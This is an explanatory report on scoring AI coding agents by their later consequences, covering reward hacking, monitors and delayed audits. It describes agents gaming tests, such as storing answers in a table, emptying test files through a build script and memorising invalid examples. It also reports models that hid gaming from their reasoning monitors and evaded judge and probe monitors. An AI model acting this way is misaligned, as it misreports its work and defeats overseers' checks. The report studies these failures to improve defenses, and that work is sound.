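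In one case, an agent's mistake carried over into its next task. Pan and colleagues asked the agent to let a program read a text string as if it were a file. The agent split the string into lines and lost the line-ending characters, so its code failed the hidden tests. In the next task, it found its faulty method in the code and reused it. The same agent solved that second task when it started from the developers' code.

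### Where the studies disagree

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code is as good to build on as human code once it passes the earlier tests. When they also removed tasks that earlier work had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on human code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). CodeThread also kept only agent code that had passed its tests, but still found that success usually fell.

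Task size may explain much of this conflict. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, the typical developer change touched 17 lines in one file, in a project of about 1,700 lines. CodeThread's clearest drops came from much larger changes, where a design choice has more chances to cause problems. CodeThread also used older models. For bug fixes, the conflict is smaller than it first appears, because Pan and colleagues' estimate for the new task alone is consistent with a drop of up to 3.8 points, close to CodeThread's average of 4.1.

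In both studies, the usual measures of messy code were poor guides to later trouble. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' changes, including extra length and complexity, and none was clearly associated with failure on the next task. They had only 36 such failures, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the rising erosion in SlopCodeBench does not by itself show that maintenance costs are rising.

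All three studies measure the maintenance burden on agents. A person may find a 240-line function much harder to read than an agent does, but testing this would mean paying many developers to work on both kinds of code.

### Gaming or lack of skill

Penalizing an agent for later costs doesn't prevent mistakes it can't avoid, and many of the coding failures look like mistakes of this kind. In 28% of the cases in which Pan and colleagues' agents passed failing tests on, the agent had produced no valid change. The agents also couldn't see the tests in any of these studies, so they had no visible score to exploit. By contrast, an executive who cuts research to meet a target could have kept the project, and would have had a reason to if pay had depended on later profit.

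Asking an agent for better code is a rough test of whether its earlier code reflected the limit of its ability. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Much of the mess was therefore a default that the agent could change. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across models, such instructions did little to slow the decline in code quality from stage to stage, so agents seem unable to prevent it even when asked.

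That default could still come from training. If developers reward models for passing tests, and nothing in the reward depends on the next change, code that is easy to extend earns no extra reward. This would fit the definition of gaming without any intent on the model's part, although none of these studies examined how the models were trained.

The distinction between lacking skill and lacking incentive also matters less for a model than for an executive, because training can change both. Rewarding an agent for later results might teach it which designs last, much as practice in the wholesaler simulation taught a model to protect its customers. But if the agent lacks skill, evaluating it over a longer period without further training would only record more failures.

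### What longer tasks do within the window

Gaming is easier to identify when the agent can see some of the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while hidden tests check the same features in combination, as real users would need them. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

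Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests widened as tasks got larger. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a weak predictor of the gap on any single task.

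The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the right output for each visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program ranked the agent's attempts only by visible score, so it picked the table.

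Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping data couldn't find columns that its code for joining tables had added. This may be gaming in the broad sense, but it may also be weak engineering. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, which suggests a lack of skill. Adding visible tests for combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler, and this mixed effect also suggests a lack of skill.

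Giving the agent more time did not reliably narrow the gap, which in most settings persisted or grew as the search continued. An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, found a similar pattern on different tasks, mainly speeding up small programs for graphics chips. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved in realistic use grew from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these failures may not be gaming, since a faster component doesn't always make the whole system faster.

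The appendix also reports tests of retrospection, in which the agent reviews its own work for signs of gaming. On the graphics-chip tasks, a 15% chance of review after each step cut the rate of false improvements from 78.5% to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% did not help. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value would work. On a second set of tasks, reviewing after every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

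A test suite can also give misleading results when the agent isn't looking for shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed a respected suite of more than 900 programs, but it passed only 83.3% of a set of hidden tests. In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The earlier suite contained only valid programs.

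### How SWE-Marathon kept exploits from paying

Longer tasks also give agents more time to attack the scoring, as Thaman's results on chains of steps suggested. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects with time limits of two to ten hours. Each would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on every project (1,300 runs), and no combination solved more than 30%.

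The agent tried at least one exploit in 13.8% of the runs and submitted work containing one in 10.2% (132 runs). None of those 132 runs earned any reward. The submission rate varied greatly between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting an exploit in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The agents probably tried exploits partly because they took less work. An attempted exploit used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest work on the same task.

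One project asked for a new version of Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, and required at least 3,000 tests to pass. The scoring program restored the original test files before running them, to undo any tampering. An agent noticed that its own build script would run after this restoration, so it used the script to empty the test files and add 3,005 trivial tests. A separate test-integrity check set the reward to zero.

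In another project, the agent had to write a program that rejects invalid files, but it wrote one that recognized the invalid examples in the public tests. The scoring program rebuilt its checks from the official specification, so the memorized answers no longer matched.

These checks worked without a longer wait. In the two-tactic model, they raised both the surfacing rate and the attribution probability within the existing window. Each project had defenses suited to its likely exploits, such as withheld answers, blocked internet access or a check that nobody had replaced the software that runs the tests. Desai and colleagues also had agents attack each project before release, and fixed 12 exploits that the attacks revealed. An evaluator who relies on one general test suite lacks these protections.

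Zero successes in 132 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The count also includes only exploits that the later audit recognized. Desai and colleagues relied on a language model to read the record of each run, so an exploit that left no trace would have looked like an honest pass. The checks did not deter attempts, because the agents were not learning from the rewards. The result therefore doesn't show whether training against such checks reduces attempts or teaches subtler ones.

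The scoring also did not generally measure how hard the finished programs would be to change. An agent could pass every integrity check and still leave code that the next agent struggles with.

### Scoring a change by how the next one goes

A developer could address that directly by using the paired design as a reward. After an agent finishes a change, a second agent attempts the same follow-up task twice, starting once from the new code and once from a reference version. The first agent is rewarded if the follow-up goes better from its code than from the reference, and penalized if it goes worse. Project histories contain many follow-up tasks, so the developer doesn't have to wait months for new ones.

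Judging the agent's code over one later change would penalize the faulty handling of text strings, which spoiled the next task. It would miss the harm in another case that Pan and colleagues describe. They asked an agent to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers had fixed the problem once for the whole program, while the agent fixed only the places that the task used. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next. At the third task, newly added code relied on the general fix, and eight of ten tests failed.

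However, much of the measured maintenance burden can be detected without a follow-up task, because most of it came from earlier tests that the agents' code already failed. Rerunning those tests takes minutes, and Pan and colleagues recommend doing so after every change. A follow-up score is worth the extra work mainly for problems that no existing test reveals.

That cost is high because a single follow-up gives little information. In 79% of Pan and colleagues' pairs, the result was the same from both starting points. With differences that noisy, a developer would need about 38 pairs of follow-up attempts to distinguish a true 14-point drop from chance for one particular change. GPT 5.5 costs an average of $1.51 per stage of SlopCodeBench, so at that rate the developer would spend about $115 to judge a change that cost $1.51. Training can average over many changes, so it could use one follow-up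 for each and accept noisy rewards, but this would still add a second or third run for every change scored.

The score would also penalize some good code. Later tasks from a project's history assume the original developers' design, and their tests sometimes expect particular function names. About a quarter of the inherited failures in Pan and colleagues' data involved mismatched names or inputs. An agent with a different but equally sound design would lose reward, so training would push it to guess what the developers had done.

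If the first change earns credit for the second, an agent also has a reason to game the score in ways that help nobody. It could weaken the tests that the next agent will run, or store likely answers where that agent will find them. It could also write code that another copy of itself handles well but a person cannot follow. MONA's loan experiment gives some reason to take this seriously, because an agent in it learned to slant its summaries when a frozen copy of the model made the decision that followed.

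An agent that could predict the follow-up task would also concentrate on the parts of the program that task needs. Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to benefit from their earlier work when it had already touched the functions involved in the next task. The agents in that study didn't know what was coming, so this wasn't gaming. To keep it that way, a developer would have to choose follow-up tasks at random and hide both the tasks and their tests. Using several different models for the follow-up would make private signals less useful, and occasionally using human programmers would show whether the code was still readable.

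### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the change

Instead of waiting, evaluators can ask someone experienced what they expect. Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, make this kind of prediction whenever they decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. The coding company Cognition turned that decision into a benchmark, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They argue that models have already shown they can write correct code, and that the open question is whether they can write good code.

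Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version in which each task is a real problem from an open-source project. Hidden tests check the agent's solution, and maintainers wrote a grading guide that covers whether the solution works, whether it breaks anything, how clean it is and whether it follows the project's conventions.

This is foresight approval in MONA's sense, because nobody waits to see how the next change goes. Two tasks before the tests exposed the problem, a maintainer might well have noticed that the scheduling program needed a general fix. Since the verdict doesn't depend on what a later agent achieves, the agent gains nothing by leaving help for its successor, unless that help itself impresses the grader.

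However, maintainers may be wrong about what causes trouble. Pan and colleagues found that breaking earlier behavior strongly affected the next agent's performance, but their evidence on tidiness was mixed. Extra length and complexity were not clearly linked to new failures, yet agents whose earlier changes were simpler than the developers' were more likely to solve tasks they had failed when starting from the developers' code. A guide that rewards both safety and tidiness therefore combines a well-supported predictor of maintenance difficulty with a weaker one, at least where agents will do the later work. An agent trained on verdicts based on it could learn to produce changes that look careful whether or not they are, just as a chatbot can learn to sound helpful.

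Cognition anticipated some of this. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the company used its own coding agent, Devin, to look for new ways to game the grading guide, and that several rounds of human review followed. It argues that this process makes maintainers' judgment more consistent but not objective. Researchers could use the paired studies to check that judgment. Without seeing what happened next, maintainers would grade the changes that Pan and colleagues collected, and researchers would compare the grades with the agents' success on the following tasks. If the grades predicted that success, a developer could use them for most changes and do follow-up runs only on a sample.

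## What deferral and clawback would mean for a trained model

Suppose follow-up runs a year later show that a coding agent's changes have made a program much harder to extend. An executive who did something equivalent might lose unvested shares or have to repay a bonus. The agent has neither, and its developer may have replaced it months earlier. Evidence from companies therefore applies only partly to trained models.

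### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets that earned points rather than finish the race.

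One remedy in contract theory is to sell the company to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of their decisions. Shares with long vesting periods do this in part. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the developer of an AI system that labels photographs on a social network might also reward the system for advertising revenue, employee retention, or the absence of bad publicity. This would bring later consequences into the reward, but a single label hardly affects any of these results, so the system would have trouble learning from them.

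Another remedy is to weaken the reward for what the evaluator can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom, whose work the paper discusses, give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary so that they don't neglect teaching creative problem-solving in order to prepare students for tests. If a developer can't measure how easy code is to maintain, rewarding the agent less for passing tests might do more good than waiting longer to score its work.

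A trained model may lack the restraints that people have outside their contracts. A person paid only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase, because they expect to pay for breaking it, lose their job or feel ashamed. A robot trained only on the number of boxes it moves has no such reason. Executives who faced clawbacks were already subject to courts, employers and their own consciences, so studies of clawbacks measure the effect of adding one more sanction. The same rule might have a different effect on an agent that faces no others.

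### Where models differ from executives

An executive may stop gaming as soon as the company announces a clawback, before anyone has lost any money. A model has no pay to forfeit, and it generally learns to avoid a penalty only if the penalty occurs during training. Clawbacks therefore lose much of their deterrent effect when applied to models. An exception might be a model that understands how its developer will respond and acts to influence that response. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "strongly strategic" and suggest that developers might even have to buy them out, giving them a reason to accept a new reward function.

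A trained model has no pay, so it also can't run out of money. In the two-tactic model, deterring tactic B over a five-year window took a penalty of about 38, which might be more than an executive has. A developer can set a penalty of any size, but a very large one can distort training. In the wholesaler simulation, Bansal and colleagues scored a failed run as a loss of $65,000. When one attempt in a group of four failed, the others looked so good by comparison that training encouraged them even when they had done worse than an earlier run. Scoring each attempt only on whether it beat the earlier run worked better.

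A late penalty also falls on a different model from the one that acted. Retraining can change every later copy, whereas taking back one executive's bonus influences other executives only by example. Late findings are therefore more useful for preventing repeats than for deterring the first offense.

Developers also control how much a model discounts the future. *Why wait?* (2026) describes trained agents as impatient by design because of the discount factor. In the two-tactic model, an impatience of 10% a year halved the largest penalty the agent could expect for tactic B. Unlike a board, which can't easily make an executive more patient, a developer can set the discount factor to 1, so a late penalty counts in full. This favors deferral for models, although a discount factor of 1 also makes learning noisier and restores the incentive for multi-step gaming that MONA removes.

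A model's harm is also easier to trace to a particular act, because a developer can save the model's state and replay its decisions. Bansal and colleagues looked at weeks in which two GPT-6 models had run out of stock and written a note to order more. The models usually didn't place the order. When the researchers replayed these cases with the missing orders placed, the business's value at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Outside a simulator, though, a developer can replay the model but not the customers, so this advantage is smaller for harms that depend on how people react.

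Finally, many copies of a model can act at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each use tactic B once on the same day. The harm from each act surfaces at a rate of 10% a year, and investigators trace it 20% of the time. The harm from a single act would take ten years to surface on average, and investigators would probably never trace it. With 1,000 acts, they should trace the first case after about 18 days. Since the copies are identical, that case is evidence about all of them. But by then the other 999 acts have already happened, and the total harm will be 12,000 instead of 12.

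Scale therefore makes a harmful habit much easier to discover, but also much more damaging if it is discovered late. The 18-day figure also assumes that harms surface at a constant rate. If every harm stayed hidden for at least two years, the developer would wait at least two years for the first case, however many copies there were.

### Learning from an outcome that arrives late

Once a harm surfaces, developers still have to work out which action to discourage, which is called the credit assignment problem. *RELACE* (2026) notes that a final outcome can be used to evaluate a whole sequence of actions but gives little guidance about any one of them. If a project fails after an agent has made 200 changes to it, a penalty spread over all of them also discourages the good ones.

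Discounting makes distant actions even harder to correct. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, an action 100 steps before the end gets credit for 37% of the final reward, and one 1,000 steps before the end gets about 0.004%. Raising γ to 1 removes the discount but gives every action the same credit, including those that had nothing to do with the result.

Unrelated events also make late outcomes noisy. Suppose a bad decision lowers a project's final score by 1, and each of 100 other decisions moves the score up or down by 1 at random. Together, the others typically move it by about 10. A developer would need about 800 projects with the bad decision and 800 without it to distinguish its effect from chance.

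Replay removes some of this noise. Bansal and colleagues restored the simulated business to a morning between days 60 and 85 and let the model continue from there four times, with the same random events. Everything before that morning was identical, so it couldn't explain differences in the final profit. But in eight of 16 such groups, either all four attempts beat the earlier run or none did, so the model learned nothing from them.

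Other methods look for when the outcome became likely. *TRACE* (2026) describes RUDDER, which gives a delayed reward to the decisions that made the final result predictable. *RELACE* adds the known outcome to the record of each earlier step and measures how much this changes the probability the model assigns to the action it took. Such methods could help with harms that follow clearly from one decision, but they don't establish what caused the harm. *KPHarness* (2026) notes that its own credit scores show only that a choice was associated with success, not that the choice caused it.

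A developer could also avoid the wait by predicting the late outcome from early signs. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to 60 days later. Waiting 60 days for every result would leave it with no data on new shows, and scoring clicks would favor shows that people soon abandon. In simulations for *Impatient Bandits* (2023), the delay alone made a system that waited for complete results do much worse than one that received the same results immediately.

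*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extends this work. Its system updates its estimate of a show's long-term appeal each day as people listen or stop listening, and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Using these partial results brought large benefits in an experiment on Spotify, and the company now uses the method for its recommendations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method learns faster when partial results contain more information about the final one. If a podcast listener stops after three days, that reveals a lot about whether they will be listening on day 60. The effects of canceling research may not show for years, and in that case the method learns no faster than one that simply waits. The prediction is also another proxy. Unlike a podcast, a chatbot in training could adapt to the predictor by learning to produce the early signs of satisfaction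 without the later benefit.

Short-term proxies can fail even when the data arrive without delay. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model to restock one product at a time, its daily scores rose but profit over 90 days fell, because products share delivery fees and cash.

### Replacing a model before its results arrive

By the time a late outcome arrives, the version that caused it may no longer be in use. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) reported the start of that series on October 1. By November 24, Bansal and colleagues had published results for three Gemini 4 models. If an outcome took 60 days to measure, the result for work Argon did on its first day would have arrived on November 30, after at least two more versions had appeared. The results could still improve a successor that shared most of Argon's training, but they would be less informative the more the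 successor differed.

Frequent replacement also affects which versions survive. Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions. Users would rate the first 8 after two weeks and 5 after a year, and they would rate the second 7 both times. If the developer chooses after two weeks, it will pick the first version. If it then replaces that version after three months, nobody will see the rating of 5 or learn that the rejected version would have done better.

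This resembles Laux's problem, in which a board dismisses a CEO after poor early results, but it doesn't require the model to respond to the threat of being replaced. Selection favors versions that do well early even if none of them has information about the coming choice. A CEO may change course after learning that the board will wait, but a developer who waits longer gets a different result only by choosing a different version.

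After retiring a version, the developer could keep measuring the results of its work, much as a CEO's pay can keep vesting after departure, and use those results to train or choose its successors. It could also keep a rejected version running for a small random group of users, which would show whether early ratings had led it to choose the wrong version. Both would require the developer to keep records and old models longer than it otherwise might.

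Developers would also benefit from knowing which parts of training produce a harmful trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. If a late audit found a new form of gaming, these measurements might help a developer correct its cause instead of penalizing the behavior.

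### When penalties hide the gaming

After companies adopted clawbacks, executives appeared to move from accounting maneuvers to operating cuts. Penalties can also change how an AI system games its reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

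*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to gaming became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with gaming became 26% more common. Among the cases where the model gamed, the share in which it didn't mention the gaming rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

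If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of cases, 100 cases at the start became 126 at the end. Silent cases would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working well. This calculation is rough because a solution can have features associated with gaming without being a case of it.

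The penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning gaming in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning gaming about as often as before. But this was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so it is weak evidence of how often Gemini 4 Argon games its reward. Google cites the run as an example of why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

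This substitution differs from the one in companies. An executive who switches from adjusting a warranty estimate to cutting research is doing something else, with different consequences. Google's model seems to have kept taking shortcuts while revealing less about them. In the two-tactic model, the penalty lowered the attribution probability, so a longer window would have been less useful after the penalty than before it.

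Penalties on a model's answers can have a similar effect. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could game by replacing the function that ran the tests. They used two kinds of monitor, a judge (a larger language model that read each answer) and a probe (a small classifier that looked for signs of gaming in the model's internal activity). When they penalized every answer that a monitor flagged, most training runs still ended in gaming.

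The model learned to evade both monitors. Among its gamed answers, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was more likely to miss both kinds of answer. With the probe, the model first learned to write answers that the probe already misclassified. Later, the model's internal activity changed in a way that made the probe worse at detecting gaming in general.

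A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that made mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors did at least as well as real ones whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

The rewards show how accurate an unpredictable monitor has to be to deter gaming. Code that runs earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, gaming earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt passed about 35% of the time and triggered a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. On these numbers, gaming earns more than honest attempts if the monitor's accuracy is below about 83%. If the model could solve half the problems honestly, that threshold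 would fall to 75%.

Easier problems should therefore make a given monitor more effective, and they also reduced gaming when there was no monitor. Every unmonitored run on the hardest set of problems ended in gaming, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set.

Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the model from gaming. Under the strongest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving only wrong answers as it learned to avoid the probe. Dropping probe-flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model still found answers that the probe misclassified. Dropping answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

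Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could game the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could gain by inventing facts. The improved designs flagged more answers and used easier problems. They also used a stronger judge or, with the probe, dropped flagged answers. The table compares the rate of gaming after training to the rate without a monitor.

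| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical answers, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

These results count against the view that penalties only hide gaming. In three of the four cases, the better design removed most or all of the gaming that training had added, with little or no loss of performance in the medical task. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure this without relying on the monitor. The biography probe's weak result has a fairly clear cause, which is that the probe caught only about 30% of the gaming that emerged in training.

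The study covers one small model, trained without written reasoning, and three tasks with known loopholes. A larger model might find subtler ways to evade a monitor. A developer who doesn't know the loophole would also have trouble telling an improved design from one that the model has learned to fool. The same caution applies to a report, covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The drop is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on whether the tests would also catch cheating that the models don't mention.

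### Auditing late outcomes without training on them

A developer can monitor a model's work for longer without rewarding the model for later outcomes. For example, a developer could train a coding agent on today's test results and maintainers' opinions, then audit a random sample of the agent's changes a year later. If the audit findings never enter the reward, training still optimizes only for the early results and gives the agent no incentive to influence the later ones.

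An audit is useful only if the developer acts on it, but acting on it brings back some pressure toward gaming. A developer who chooses among eight finished versions by their audit results will favor any version that happens to look good in audits. This pressure is much weaker than that from thousands of training updates based on the same results, but it grows if the developer keeps adjusting training until the audit improves. It would be safer to correct the specific fault, for instance by adding a missing test, and then audit different work next time.

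However, a model can still fool an audit that was kept out of training. Wong and colleagues took answers from runs in which the model had learned to fool one judge, and showed them to three judges not used in training. The original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other three judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. A late audit in which another language model reads the same code could therefore miss the same problems. Checking whether later changes failed would be more independent, because a persuasive explanation doesn't make the next change easier.

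It also matters whether the agent can predict the review date. If an evaluator always reviews work after three years, an agent that knows this can choose a tactic whose harm appears after four years and face no penalty. If the evaluator instead picks a date at random between years one and five, the average wait is still three years, but the review has a 25% chance of coming after the harm appears. With a penalty of 10 and a 90% chance of tracing the harm, the expected penalty rises from 0 to 2.25.

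The drawback of random dates is that harm appearing in year two would be missed a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty would fall from 9 to 6.75. An agent that gains 2 from either tactic would stop using both. An agent that gains 3 would still choose the slower harm, and to deter it the evaluator would need better tracing or a larger penalty.

That reasoning applies to an executive who knows the rule. A model that never experienced a late review in training has no learned reason to avoid one, so unannounced reviews would mainly reveal its conduct and do little to deter misconduct. Models often suspect that they are being tested, and Apollo Research quotes model reasoning about whether hidden tests will run and whether anyone will notice a broken rule. Reviewing ordinary work long after the model has finished it avoids part of this problem, because the work contains no sign that a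 review will follow.

Better tracing seems more valuable for models than for executives, because developers can collect much more evidence about a model. They could record which version did each piece of work, what information it had and what it wrote in its reasoning, and they could keep that version to replay the decision. Google's result is a reason not to train against that reasoning, because a developer who does so may lose the record that would later explain a harm. Keeping records for years also creates risks for users, because real conversations and code contain private information.

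A developer who has saved a training run and discovers a harm late can also, in principle, retrain the model from before it learned the habit, whereas a company can't go back and give a finance chief different incentives. Wong and colleagues built a probe from the gaming they had seen in three runs, then repeated those runs from the start with the probe in place. None of the three ended in gaming, and the model's internal activity didn't shift to avoid the probe. When they used the probe in new runs, it still reduced gaming, but the internal activity did shift. They think repeating whole runs would usually take too much computing power for large models.

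Staged release limits the harm that can build up before anyone notices, but releasing fewer copies also slows discovery in proportion. If the developer of the 1,000 copies had released only 50 at first, the total harm would have been 600 instead of 12,000, and the first traced case would have come after about a year instead of 18 days.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the underlying choice as releasing a system now or waiting for information that would improve its reward. Few developers that replace their models every few weeks would accept a first stage of a year. A shorter first stage would still reveal harms that surface quickly. To find slower harms, the developer could extend access after a few weeks but keep following the first group's work, and so learn of a harm months before it would affect most of the later users. Raising the attribution probability from 20% to 80% would cut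 the expected wait for a traced case among the first 50 copies from a year to three months, without exposing anyone else.
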